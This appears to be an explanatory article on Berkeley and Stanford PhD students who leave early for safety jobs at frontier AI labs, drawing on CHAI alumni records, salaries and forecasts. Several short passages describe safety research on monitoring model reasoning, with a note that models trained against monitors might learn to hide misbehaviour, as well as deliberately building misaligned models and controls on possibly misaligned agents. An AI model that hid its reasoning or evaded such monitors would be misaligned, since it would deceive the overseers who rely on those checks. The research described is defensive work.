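# Doctoral students who leave Berkeley and Stanford before graduating for safety jobs at frontier AI labs

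## PhD programmes, frontier labs and what leaving unfinished means

A doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, or Stanford University usually takes five to six years, and for most of that time the student works as a paid researcher in one professor's group. Some students leave before finishing to join safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, three of the companies that train the most capable general AI models, known as frontier labs. Safety teams mainly work on making models do what their developers intend, explaining how the models work internally, testing them for dangerous abilities or preventing their misuse. People in the field often say that such departures have become more common since 2022, which may well be true, but nobody appears to have published a count.

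### The degree, year by year

Both programmes start with courses, move on to examinations and end with a dissertation, a long written account of the student's original research.

Students spend most of their first year finding an advisor, the professor who will supervise their research. At Stanford, new students work with one to three professors in rotation before they settle with one, according to *Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science*, the university's official description of the programme. Berkeley students have two semesters to explore before they must name a permanent advisor or lose the right to continue. Under UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), for students of electrical engineering and computer sciences, the advisor evaluates the research, decides when the thesis is ready, usually chairs the committee that approves it, and is the first person to ask about funding.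 Students may switch advisors, though the department warns that it can be awkward to leave someone "who has invested time, energy, and financial support in you".

Courses and examinations take up much of the next two or three years. A Berkeley student needs at least 24 units of graded coursework, or six or eight courses, and takes a preliminary oral examination by the third semester. In computer science, two professors examine the student on one research area for 50 to 60 minutes. A bigger qualifying examination follows, in which four examiners question the student on the field and, in the format most students choose, on a thesis proposal. The formal deadline is the sixth semester, but computer science students usually take this combined version by the end of their fourth year. Across the Berkeley campus, only 6 percent of students since 1975 have failed at the first attempt, so a student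 who leaves around this point has probably not flunked out.

After the qualifying examination, Berkeley students apply for advancement to candidacy, which means that their examinations are over and mainly the dissertation remains. Candidates must also have taught for the equivalent of one half-time semester and one quarter-time semester, and must give a one-hour public talk on their results before they file the dissertation.

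Candidacy comes earlier at Stanford than at Berkeley. Stanford students should reach it by the end of their second year, once they have an advisor and enough courses, and they then have five years to finish everything else. The qualifying examination is due by the end of the third year and the thesis proposal by the spring of the fourth, so a student who leaves Stanford as a candidate may still have had most of the requirements ahead. Stanford University's *PhD*, the department's requirements page, describes a closer match to Berkeley's candidacy, a special registration status called TGR for students who have only the oral defence and the dissertation left.

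Students do not normally pay for their doctoral studies. Berkeley's department covers its doctoral students' tuition, fees, and health and dental insurance, and gives them a stipend or salary, as long as they make good progress. In the first year the money may come from a fellowship. Later it usually comes as pay for research, except in semesters when the student teaches. Many students continue their research over the summer, while others work at an industrial or government laboratory. A summer at a company is an obvious way for the student and the company to get to know each other. However, Berkeley tells new students that most advisors will expect a rate of progress that discourages them from continuing to work in industry during the degree.

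Berkeley's target for finishing the PhD is 11 semesters, or 5.5 years, and *About the Program*, an archived catalogue page, gives a range of 5.5 to 6 years. Stanford lists its programme at six years, and the department there puts the average at five to six.

Measured times agree with these. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* uses a national survey of new doctorates. The 1,772 people who received a computer science doctorate in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme. Two medians covering doctorates in all fields happen to match this number. University of California's *Ready for the Systemwide Congress on Innovations in Graduate Education* (2023) gives a median of 5.7 years of registration, and six years of elapsed time,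 across all its campuses. Wally Boston's blog post *PhD Completion Rates* cites a Stanford median of 5.7 years for 3,993 doctoral graduates between 2018 and 2023.

None of these figures is for Berkeley or Stanford computer science alone. Another limitation is that time-to-degree medians include only people who got the degree. A student who joins a lab in the fourth year and never returns is left out, so the median could stay at 5.7 while departures doubled.

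### What safety teams do, and why they are close by

Two kinds of safety work recur in the departures. One is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A problem in this field is that people correct a model's mistakes during training, but a sufficiently capable model might make mistakes they cannot recognise. In December 2023 a team at OpenAI tested a small-scale version of this problem. It had a weak model, about as capable as the company's 2019 system GPT-2, label the answers to a set of tasks, then trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those flawed labels to see whether it would copy the errors. GPT-4 mostly did better than the weak model. On language tasks, with an adjusted training method, it performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two models of intermediate strength, but below what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels.

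Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model that appeared when it processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, or pictures of the bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects and described itself as the bridge. If researchers could find a pattern for deception as reliably, they could check a model for deception without relying on its descriptions of itself.

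The labs' locations make it easy to move to such a team. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, across the bay from Berkeley, so a Berkeley student can take the job without moving. Stanford is some 35 miles south of the city but only a few miles from Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Google DeepMind has staff, although DeepMind is based in London. According to University of California data, 57 percent of Berkeley's doctoral graduates in engineering and computer science stay in the state.

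Research at the two universities is also close to the labs' work. The Berkeley professor Stuart Russell founded the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 to work on alignment, and in 2021 Stanford set up a Center for Research on Foundation Models, which studies the kind of large general model that the labs build. OpenAI's founding group included John Schulman, who earned his doctorate at Berkeley, and Andrej Karpathy, who earned his at Stanford. Berkeley also allows an off-campus researcher "of sufficient distinction" to supervise a doctoral student, by special request, if a professor acts as co-advisor.

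All of this was already true before 2022, so although nearness to the labs helps explain why students leave these two universities in particular, it doesn't explain a rise in departures.

### Five outcomes that sound alike

If a fourth-year Berkeley student accepts an offer from Anthropic and her friends say that she "left her PhD for Anthropic", they could mean at least five things.

A doctoral student who accepts a job at a lab might write up the results she already has and graduate before she starts. She might instead start the job, stay registered and file her dissertation some months later. She might take a leave of absence, an approved, time-limited break that lets her return to her programme. She might also withdraw, either with a master's degree or without any further degree.

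A master's degree does not necessarily show when a student decided to leave a PhD programme. Berkeley's doctoral students can earn one along the way by completing 24 units of coursework and a thesis or project report, and many do so while intending to finish the PhD. Of the people who received computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024, 52.6 percent had also earned a master's at the same university. A student who leaves with a master's may have earned it two years before any lab got in touch.

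Leaving unfinished means taking a full-time job before the university awards the PhD, whether the student withdraws or takes a leave and may return. The table compares this definition with the categories that Stanford University's *Doctoral Completion & Time-to-degree* uses in its published statistics.

| What the student does | Stanford's category | Leaving unfinished? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finishes early, then starts the job | Completed | No |
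| Starts the job, stays registered, files the dissertation | Current, then completed | No |
| Takes a leave of absence for the job | Current | Yes |
| Withdraws with a master's degree | Discontinued | Yes |
| Withdraws with nothing further | Discontinued | Yes |

Whether a leave of absence counts as leaving unfinished is debatable. Some students come back, so one could wait to see before counting it. But the advisor's group loses the student from the day she starts the job, and outsiders sometimes can't tell a leave that will end in return from one that has quietly become a resignation. Finishing the dissertation while employed doesn't count as long as the student is really making progress on it, but it becomes leaving unfinished if she gives up and withdraws.

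One student may also pass through several rows in turn, going on leave, letting the leave lapse and withdrawing, and then trying to return. Berkeley requires a returning student to have a letter from a professor promising academic, research and financial support, and the department does not guarantee readmission.

These categories make it impossible to tell from the published statistics how common the pattern is. Stanford University counts students on approved leave as current, so one who has worked at a lab for a year looks the same in the data as one on campus. Its time-to-degree clock keeps running during leave, so a student who spends three years at a company and then returns to finish will appear unusually slow. The "Discontinued" category combines students who left for a lab, fell ill, lost interest or moved to a master's programme, and does not record where they went.

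Berkeley may have better data. Every student who leaves the department, including those who withdraw, must complete an exit survey, and the department's leadership receives the aggregate results without identifying details. If the survey includes a question about the student's next employer, the results would be the closest thing to a count that either university has.

### Why people date the change to 2022

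Safety teams existed well before then. OpenAI and DeepMind both employed alignment researchers in the 2010s, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as its declared purpose. But these employers were small, and few people outside the field had heard of them.

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its own chatbot, Claude, on the same day. In April Google merged its two main AI research divisions into Google DeepMind. The three companies were now competing openly, with a great deal of money behind them. As they released models to the public, their safety teams had more work and grew.

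On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, but the team lasted less than a year. In December 2023 OpenAI, which was already hiring people out of universities, also offered to pay for alignment research inside them through one-year fellowships for graduate students. Each fellowship was worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

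A student who entered Berkeley in the autumn of 2020 was in her fifth semester when ChatGPT appeared and, at the target pace, would finish at the end of 2025. OpenAI formed and disbanded its Superalignment team during her degree. A student who entered in the autumn of 2023 would finish at the end of 2028, about a year and a half after the date by which OpenAI had hoped to solve the alignment problem. Anyone who took that schedule seriously had reason to question the value of the last two years of a dissertation.

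There is a good case that 2022 was a turning point for the employers, but we can only infer that it was one for the students. A student who joined DeepMind from Stanford in 2017 was unlikely to make the news. After ChatGPT, the companies had more jobs to fill and far more public attention, and both would make departures more visible even if the rate had not changed.

If more students are leaving than before, there are three effects to consider. Advisors' groups lose a researcher at about the stage when years of training start to produce results, and perhaps also a half-finished project and a mentor for newer students. Published safety research may change, because the work moves to an employer that has more computing power and also decides which of its researchers' findings can be published. Former students may become less independent, since owning a lab's shares and having signed its agreements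 could make it harder for them to criticise it, although they will also know much more about it.

The size of these effects depends on what the student would have done had she stayed. Industry was already a likely destination. The University of California reports that 50 percent of its doctoral alumni in engineering and computer science work for a business, against 21 percent at a research university. If she would have joined the same lab eighteen months later with a degree, her advisor loses eighteen months of work and the published literature loses perhaps a few papers. If she would have become a professor, the loss is considerably larger and includes the students she would have trained.

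## Who has left, and how far the public record goes

Students who leave a PhD do not have to announce it, and universities do not publish their names. Evidence about a particular person therefore comes from comparing dates, usually the start date of a degree on one web page with the start date of a job on another. Such comparisons show that at least two Berkeley students were working on safety at a frontier lab less than three years into a degree that normally takes five or six. The pages seldom show whether a student withdrew, went on leave or finished the degree while working.

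### Fifteen former students of one centre

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the alignment group Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, keeps a public list of its current and past members called *Our People*. In September 2026 the list had 15 former Berkeley PhD students among the alumni. Most entries give the student's years in the programme and current employer. The list is a better starting point than news stories or social media posts because it includes people whose departures attracted no public attention.

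Five of the biographies mention a completed doctorate. Berkeley's online dissertation archive confirms two more, Gleave's (*Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2022) and Hadfield-Menell's (*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). In the table, "open" means only that CHAI's biography doesn't mention the degree, and the person may well have a dissertation on file.

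| Student | Years CHAI gives | Current job on CHAI's list | Doctorate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Stanford, assistant professor | Yes |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Princeton, assistant professor | Open |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | MIT, assistant professor | Yes, dissertation 2021 |
| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind | Open |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Cruise | Yes, 2021 |
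| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Hortus AI | Yes, 2021 |
| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | FAR AI | Yes, 2021 |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety | Open |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Meta | Yes |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR AI | Yes, dissertation 2022 |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind | Open |
| Lawrence Chan | 2023 only | METR | Still pursuing it |
| Olivia Watkins | 2019–2024 | OpenAI | Open |
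| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | OpenAI | Open |
| Daniel Filan | None | MATS | Still pursuing it |

Four of the 15 work at a frontier lab. Shah and Dennis are at Google DeepMind, and Watkins and Toyer are at OpenAI. Only Shah's and Toyer's entries name a safety team. CHAI doesn't say whether any of the four finished their degrees, so going by its list alone, the number who didn't could be anywhere from zero to four.

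Leaning towards four would be a mistake, because CHAI's list also doesn't say whether Fisac finished his degree, and he is an assistant professor at Princeton, a job that normally requires a doctorate. The biographies seem to mention some people's degrees and omit others' without any system.

Of the other 11 alumni, five work at non-profits that do safety research or train people for it, three are professors, and three work for other companies. Safety non-profits therefore employ slightly more CHAI alumni than the frontier labs do.

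The years CHAI lists don't show who finished either. It lists Gleave in the programme until 2023, though his dissertation is from 2022. It has Hadfield-Menell and Kurutach leaving in 2020, though Hadfield-Menell submitted his dissertation in summer 2021 and Kurutach graduated that year. The end dates can be a year early or late, and presumably mark when someone stopped working at the centre.

This uncertainty matters most for Toyer and Watkins, who left after the labs began their rapid growth. CHAI's *Sam Toyer* lists him as Russell's student from 2018 to 2024, and six years is a normal length for a finished degree. Watkins was in the programme from autumn 2019 to spring 2024, or ten semesters, one short of Berkeley's target. Her website, *Olivia Grace Watkins*, doesn't settle whether she finished, because it describes her research as it stood around 2021.

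Judging only by the length of time between their dates on CHAI's list, Toyer and Watkins seem more likely to have finished their doctorates, or nearly finished, than to have left halfway. But a student who left in the fifth year with one chapter to write could have the same dates as one who graduated.

A case from Harvard shows how easily a page of this kind can mislead. Pehlevan Group's *Trenton Bricken*, a page for a former member of the research group, lists a PhD programme, then another laboratory, then Anthropic, without mentioning a degree. Someone collecting examples of dropouts could easily have added his name. But Bricken has a doctorate in systems biology, as he writes in MATS's *Trenton Bricken*, his profile for a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors.

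### Two students who reached a lab midway

Erik Jenner is the best-documented case of a Berkeley student moving to a lab's safety team partway through the usual length of the degree. As a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, he interned at CHAI, where he worked with Gleave on making reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour during training, easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supports work on AI risk, describes him on its page *Erik Jenner* as an incoming Berkeley PhD student in the class of 2022, with Russell as his advisor.

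Jenner joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. The team is the company's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, and he has worked there on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

Jenner was in the sixth semester of the PhD in February 2025. Berkeley's target for the degree is 11 semesters, and computer science students there usually take the qualifying examination by about the eighth. A student who leaves this early may therefore have more left to complete than the dissertation.

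MATS describes Jenner's time as a PhD student in the past tense, but CHAI still listed him as a current student in September 2026, 19 months after he changed employer. He may have withdrawn, or he may be on leave, which would make CHAI's list formally correct. The list may also be out of date. Neither organisation says whether he has a degree.

Johannes Treutlein started at Berkeley in the same autumn and with the same advisor. He had spent the summer of 2022 in the first full-scale MATS programme, which had 31 trainees and seven mentors. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment. The two wrote a paper on the risks of models that make predictions, which came out of the programme, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein*. Future of Life Institute's *Johannes Treutlein* describes him at about that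 time as an incoming Berkeley student studying whether a model's objectives hold up in unfamiliar situations.

Since 2024 Treutlein has worked at Anthropic on alignment stress-testing, which broadly means looking for ways safety measures could fail. MATS doesn't give the month he started, so he had completed between three and five semesters by then. CHAI lists him, too, as a current student, in a biography that still calls him a first-year.

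Jenner and Treutlein both had research contacts in alignment before they began the degree, and both had studied at several universities. A lab would plausibly have hired either of them in 2022, in which case the PhD may have been a detour on the way to a lab job. But both chose to start a PhD, and by Berkeley's target they would have finished around the end of 2027. That is more than a year away, so even a complete record might not yet show whether they left for good.

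### Two cases at the edges

Collin Burns is better known than Jenner or Treutlein, but his case is harder because his public pages contain fewer dates. He was a second-year machine learning student at Berkeley, working with the professors Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein, when he gave an interview about his paper on extracting what a language model knows without human labels. In December 2023 OpenAI published its experiment in which weak models supervised stronger ones, with Burns as the first of 12 authors.

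Collin Burns may have left Berkeley for OpenAI, but his status is unresolved. His website lists four papers and gives no employer or degree. Authorship shows that he worked with OpenAI's team, but not on what terms, since interns and visitors also write papers with companies. It also does not show whether he later returned to finish his doctorate.

Lawrence Chan, one of two CHAI alumni whose biographies describe an unfinished degree, is a borderline case because of his employer. By January 2023 he had moved from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit where he studied interpretability, to METR, another non-profit. METR tests what large models can do, including models from the frontier labs, but does not train frontier models itself. CHAI says he is "also pursuing a PhD" with Russell and another Berkeley professor, Anca Dragan, but that wording may be several years old. The other biography may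 also be several years old. It calls Daniel Filan a PhD student of Russell's, although CHAI lists his job as research manager at MATS.

Chan would not count as a departure to a frontier lab, but he could count in a broader tally of students who take full-time safety jobs before graduating. To an advisor, a student at METR may be as absent as one at Anthropic. But Chan belongs in a different group for questions about company shares, or about whether an employer can withhold a researcher's findings for commercial reasons. Anyone who quotes a total should say whether it includes the non-profits, since they employ a third of CHAI's alumni.

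### Students who finished first

A few departures may seem like many unless they are compared with the number of students who finish and then join the same companies. CHAI's page lists one such graduate outside its alumni section, as an affiliate. He is Scott Emmons, who received his Berkeley PhD under Russell and is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

The Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab (BAIR) is a much larger group than CHAI, and its work runs from robotics to language models. *2026 BAIR Graduate Showcase* (BAIR, 2026), its yearly celebration of new graduates, came out in June 2026 and includes two more CHAI students: Hanlin Zhu, who was going to OpenAI, and Niklas Lauffer, who was going to Google DeepMind. CHAI still listed both as current students three months later, as it did Jenner and Treutlein.

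CHAI's page lists nine former or nominally current Berkeley PhD students with jobs at the three frontier labs. According to CHAI or BAIR, three of them (Emmons, Zhu and Lauffer) have doctorates. Four others (Shah, Dennis, Watkins and Toyer) spent about as long in the programme as a PhD normally takes, but CHAI doesn't say whether they graduated. Only Jenner and Treutlein have dates that are clearly too close together for a normal PhD.

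This comparison is rough, since CHAI probably doesn't know where every former member works. Still, its page suggests that people who go from the centre to a lab usually complete most or all of a doctorate first. Only four of the nine are on record as working on a safety team or on a specific kind of safety work: Shah and Toyer in their CHAI entries, and Jenner and Treutlein in their MATS profiles. The others have titles such as "Research Scientist" or "Member of Technical Staff", which a lab could give to someone working on almost anything.

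BAIR's showcase of finished students lists 37 people, 20 of whom named the organisation they were joining. Zhu, Lauffer and Lisa Dunlap were going to frontier labs. Dunlap works on auditing generative models and was joining Anthropic as a research engineer. Another three were joining xAI, Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab, which also develop general models. Five were taking academic posts, including one who also listed a job at Amazon. Most of the others were going to companies in robotics, chips, self-driving cars, health and finance.

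Three of BAIR's 2026 graduates named one of the three frontier labs as their next employer. If three students a year also left early for those labs, early leavers would match that number. A few early departures could therefore greatly change how the labs recruit from Berkeley, even if they barely altered the department's completion rate.

Two of the 37 people in the showcase describe themselves as PhD candidates, so some may not yet have filed their dissertations when BAIR congratulated them. The showcase also doesn't cover all of Berkeley's computer science graduates, and several of those without a named employer were still looking for work. The count of three frontier-lab jobs is therefore a minimum.

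Earlier safety researchers at OpenAI also completed PhDs at Berkeley. Paul Christiano received his from the university's theory group before he ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Achiam writes in *Just Josh a wobsite about nerd things* that he graduated in 2021 with a dissertation on exploration and safety, and that he worked at OpenAI as a research scientist, mainly on AI safety. He doesn't give the year he joined, so he may have started the job before or after finishing the degree. If he started before, he would have looked like a departure until he graduated, and any list that included him would have needed correcting.

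### Stanford

All the cases so far come from Berkeley except Bricken's, which comes from Harvard. This is not evidence that Stanford students leave less often, because Berkeley students are unusually easy to trace. CHAI, a safety centre there, lists students' years and employers together on one page. Stanford's completion statistics do not show how often its students leave for safety jobs.

Stanford doctoral graduates at the labs are easier to find. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, completed his computer science PhD with Noah Goodman. His profile on the website of FAR AI, the non-profit that Gleave founded, lists an interpretability paper from October 2023. Tamkin and his co-authors modified neural networks, with little loss of performance, so that each layer had to express its activity as a list of codes that are either on or off, which is easier to read than a long list of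 numbers.

Ben Plaut finished his PhD at Stanford and then went into academic safety research. He joined CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher under Russell and studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs. The cases of Tamkin and Plaut show only that people who finish a Stanford PhD can go on to safety careers inside or outside a lab. Comparing departure rates at the two universities would require the names of Stanford students who entered in a given year, regardless of what they did later.

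### Which departures stay out of sight

Public cases overrepresent people who were already known. Burns had a widely discussed paper, and strangers could recognise his name from cubing. People discussing students who leave for the labs are likely to think of someone like him, and a few repeated examples can make the practice seem more common than it is. One person can also appear several times. Jenner is listed twice on CHAI's page, as a current student and as a former intern, and has a page each at MATS and the Future of Life Institute.

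Who appears in the public record also depends on how the information gets published. The lab employers and start dates for Jenner and Treutlein come from their MATS profiles, which exist because Treutlein went through the programme and Jenner is a mentor. A Berkeley student who joined Anthropic through a professor's introduction and had no connection with MATS might leave no public trace except a LinkedIn profile.

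CHAI's list of current students probably includes some who have left. In September 2026 it had 20 PhD students, seven of whom had entered in 2019 or 2020. A typical Berkeley computer science student would have finished within six years. Some of the seven may be taking longer, and others may have graduated without anyone updating the page, as happened with Zhu and Lauffer. It would not be surprising if one or two had moved to a company before finishing, but the page doesn't show which explanation applies to whom.

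The biographies are out of date in other ways too. Hadfield-Menell's describes him as due to start at MIT in July 2021, and that of a student who began the PhD in 2023 describes him as an undergraduate at MIT. A student's listing among the centre's current members is therefore weak evidence that the student is still there.

CHAI's alumni entries feature the current job, so they can also hide an earlier move to a lab. Some alumni have changed jobs. Gates was a postdoc at Stanford and is now at FAR AI, and Fisac worked at Waymo, the self-driving car company, before Princeton. Someone who left Berkeley for OpenAI in 2022 and moved to a non-profit in 2025 could appear on the list only as a non-profit employee. This is more likely the longer ago the student left.

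Dissertations are better evidence than biographies, but they are more useful for showing that a student finished than that a student left. The title page of Gleave's dissertation shows that he submitted it for the doctorate. A missing dissertation is much weaker evidence, because the student may still be writing or may have asked the university to delay its release. Confirming that someone left without the degree requires a statement from that person, the university or the employer, and a researcher with a good job at a lab has little reason to publish one.

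### Has it grown since 2022?

CHAI's alumni list provides some evidence that the labs have become a more common destination. Of the seven former students with an end date before 2022, one (Shah) is at a frontier lab. Of the seven with an end date of 2022 or later, three (Dennis, Watkins and Toyer) are. These numbers are so small that one person's choice could have changed the increase considerably. They also cover lab jobs in general, including those of people who finished their doctorates, and the labs were hiring many more people of every kind.

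CHAI gives both a start and an end year for 13 of the alumni, who stayed between four and seven years, with a median of five. Jenner and Treutlein, who both entered in 2022, were at labs in less than three years. This pattern is consistent with early departures having been rare and then becoming more common.

The public record could show an increase in early departures even if the true number had not changed. CHAI's alumni section omits Jenner and Treutlein, whose early moves to a lab are the only two that the other pages reveal, and it could have missed similar moves in 2017 or 2018. Their moves are visible now because of MATS, which ran its first full-scale programme in the summer of 2022. A student who left Berkeley for OpenAI five years earlier would have had no MATS profile at the time and might never have got one. The evidence for early departures therefore improved in the same year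 that departures are supposed to have increased.

A fair test would count how many of a programme's entrants in a given year had a full-time job at a lab, and no doctorate, three years later. CHAI's page allows a crude version for a single year. Two of the four students on it who entered in the autumn of 2022 were working at frontier labs before their fourth year began. This proportion is probably not typical of Berkeley's computer science students, since examples would be easier to find if it were, and CHAI attracts people who already care about AI safety. Four students are also too few to generalise from. Repeating the exercise for students who entered in 2016 or 2018 would require the names of those who left CHAI early, which are more likely to be in the department's enrolment records than on the centre's website.

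## Why students leave: pay, computing power and beliefs about time

No Berkeley or Stanford student known to have left for a lab seems to have published the reasons, so the evidence about motives is indirect. The labs' job adverts show what a student would gain by moving, and people who work on AI safety have written a good deal of career advice for and against doctorates. The likely motives are the pay, the labs' computers and models, and a belief that there may not be much time left. A student could expect the pay and the models to still be there after she graduated, so they explain her interest in the job better than her decision to leave early. The belief about time bears directly on that decision.

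### Pay

From 1 October 2026, the University of California's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* sets pay for a half-time research assistant at Berkeley at $3,174 to $4,480 a month, or $38,088 to $53,760 a year (University of California, 2026). The scale covers every campus and has six steps, and a Berkeley computer science student could be on any step. The university sets these rates under its contract with the United Auto Workers, the union that represents its student workers.

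Stanford pays more than Berkeley. Its contract with its graduate workers' union sets a minimum of $58,460 for 2026–27, up from $54,952 at the start of 2025, according to Stanford's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions*. Even the top step of Berkeley's pay scale is about $4,700 lower.

The stipend is only part of what a university provides. The University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a student researcher at the Irvine campus who is on the top pay step, comes from outside California and has dependants. The student's wages for 2025–26 were $52,212, and tuition, fees, health insurance and child care brought the total to $102,943. But most of the difference is tuition and fees that the university charges and then covers, so it doesn't help the student pay rent.

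A student doesn't need a doctorate to get a safety job at a lab. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* asks for "a PhD or equivalent experience", and its *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* and *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* mention no degree. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Scientist, Interpretability* ask for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent and three years' experience in software or machine learning, which may include research. A student in the fourth year of a machine learning PhD might well qualify for any of the six jobs.

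| Job | Base salary | Lowest salary as a multiple of Stanford's minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety and alignment | $174,000–$253,000 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI, monitoring models' reasoning | $250,000–$445,000 | 4.3 |
| OpenAI, alignment | $295,000–$500,000 | 5.0 |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | 6.0 |
| Anthropic, interpretability | $350,000–$850,000 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | 6.5 |

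All three companies add shares to these salaries, and Google DeepMind also has a target bonus of 15 percent. The gap between lab and university pay has probably widened recently. An earlier copy of Anthropic's Alignment Science advert offered $315,000 to $340,000, and the top of the range has since risen by 47 percent. Neither copy is dated, but both mention the company's report on Claude 4, a model it released in May 2025.

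Suppose a Stanford student on minimum pay could start at Anthropic for $350,000 and has three years of her degree left. Staying would cost her about $875,000 before tax, excluding shares. If the doctorate later raised her salary by $50,000 a year, she would need more than 17 years to earn that back. Labs don't publish what they pay people with and without doctorates for the same job, so the premium could be larger than $50,000, or zero.

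That is a strong financial reason to leave, but it applies to any machine learning student a lab would hire, whether or not she cares about safety. Published advice for safety researchers is mostly about reasons other than pay. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by a safety researcher who quit a doctoral programme in Germany, gives six reasons against the degree, none of them money. That is unsurprising, since the essay is for people who choose careers by their effect on the world, and such people may also be reluctant to mention pay. But someone who plans to give away most of her income also has a reason to want a larger one, and Anthropic offers to match employees' donations of shares.

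### Computing power and access to models

Anyone can send questions to a released model and read its answers, but some safety research needs more than that. Whether a student can do such research at a university depends on what else it needs.

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to see its internal computations. The researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet could do so because they worked for Anthropic, which owns the model. Anthropic's team has since traced chains of such patterns in Haiku 3.5, another of its commercial models, to study how the model plans, how it combines several facts to reach an answer, and whether the reasoning it writes out matches its internal computation. A Berkeley student can use similar methods on models whose developers publish the weights, but she can't find out whether the results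 hold for Claude.

Other experiments need control over training. One team at OpenAI studies whether people can rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to catch misbehaviour, and which stages of training make that reasoning easier or harder to read. Testing the effect of one stage means changing it, keeping the others fixed, and comparing the resulting models. A university can do this with a small model, but doing it with a large one is extremely expensive. The team also runs monitors on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour. When a monitor detects misbehaviour, staff use the finding to correct the scoring or the tasks. They don't directly train the model to satisfy the monitor, presumably because it might learn to hide the misbehaviour instead. Jenner also works on monitoring models' reasoning,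 at Google DeepMind.

OpenAI has a separate group that works on pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes tests of how and when unsafe behaviours and goals emerge during training. Testing a finished model would miss much of this, so the researchers presumably need versions saved partway through. OpenAI's agent safety team turns real-world failures into training material, which requires records of those failures and the ability to train the model.

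Some safety work requires access to unreleased models. Before releasing a model, Anthropic's alignment researchers assess it for worrying behaviour and document the most serious problems. Other work requires access to a company's internal systems. Outside researchers could propose controls for the agents Google DeepMind uses internally, but only the company can install those controls. Its safety team builds them as a second line of defence in case an agent is misaligned.

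Plenty of safety research doesn't need a frontier lab's computing power. At Anthropic, alignment stress-testing, which is Treutlein's field, includes creating models with alignment failures to see how they arise. Researchers can also do that with small open models. In a reply to a reader of *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, the former student calls computing power a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with around seven billion weights, then hope that someone with a bigger budget tries it at scale. They can also build benchmarks, attack models to find weaknesses and do theoretical work without much equipment. But the former student often dropped experiments for lack of computing power.

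The German programme may have been less well equipped than Berkeley or Stanford, and money can solve part of the problem. OpenAI's graduate fellowships, for example, included money for computing. But a grant cannot buy the weights of an unreleased model, so the access argument is strongest for students whose projects depend on a lab's own models and much weaker for those who mainly want faster computers.

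The former student also argues that lab staff hear about urgent safety problems as they arise and can apply their solutions directly, while academics sometimes spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter. This seems right for problems in today's models but less convincing for basic research, which the essay exempts because such research is meant to supply material for later breakthroughs.

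### Timelines

In AI safety, a person's timelines are her beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of capability. The argument for leaving because of short timelines is roughly that safety research is most useful before AI can do the research itself or cause irreversible harm. On this view, if AI could reach that point within a few years, a researcher may have few useful years left and shouldn't use them to write a dissertation.

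Forecasters disagree widely about the dates. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published two median estimates, mid-2028 and mid-2030, for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system that could take over an AI company's programming. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reported that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100.

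A student who started at Berkeley in autumn 2026 would finish at the end of 2031 at the department's target pace. The two AI Futures medians fall at the end of her second and fourth years, and the institute's median falls more than 18 years after she finishes. A student who started in 2023 is more likely to be weighing an offer now. For her, one AI Futures median falls a few months before the end of her degree and the other about 18 months after it.

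This disagreement is partly about what to forecast. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that writes all of a company's code might still be a poor lawyer or an unreliable judge of which experiments to run, so someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2028 and AGI much later. The 2050 figure is also based on the assumption that AGI will arrive this century.

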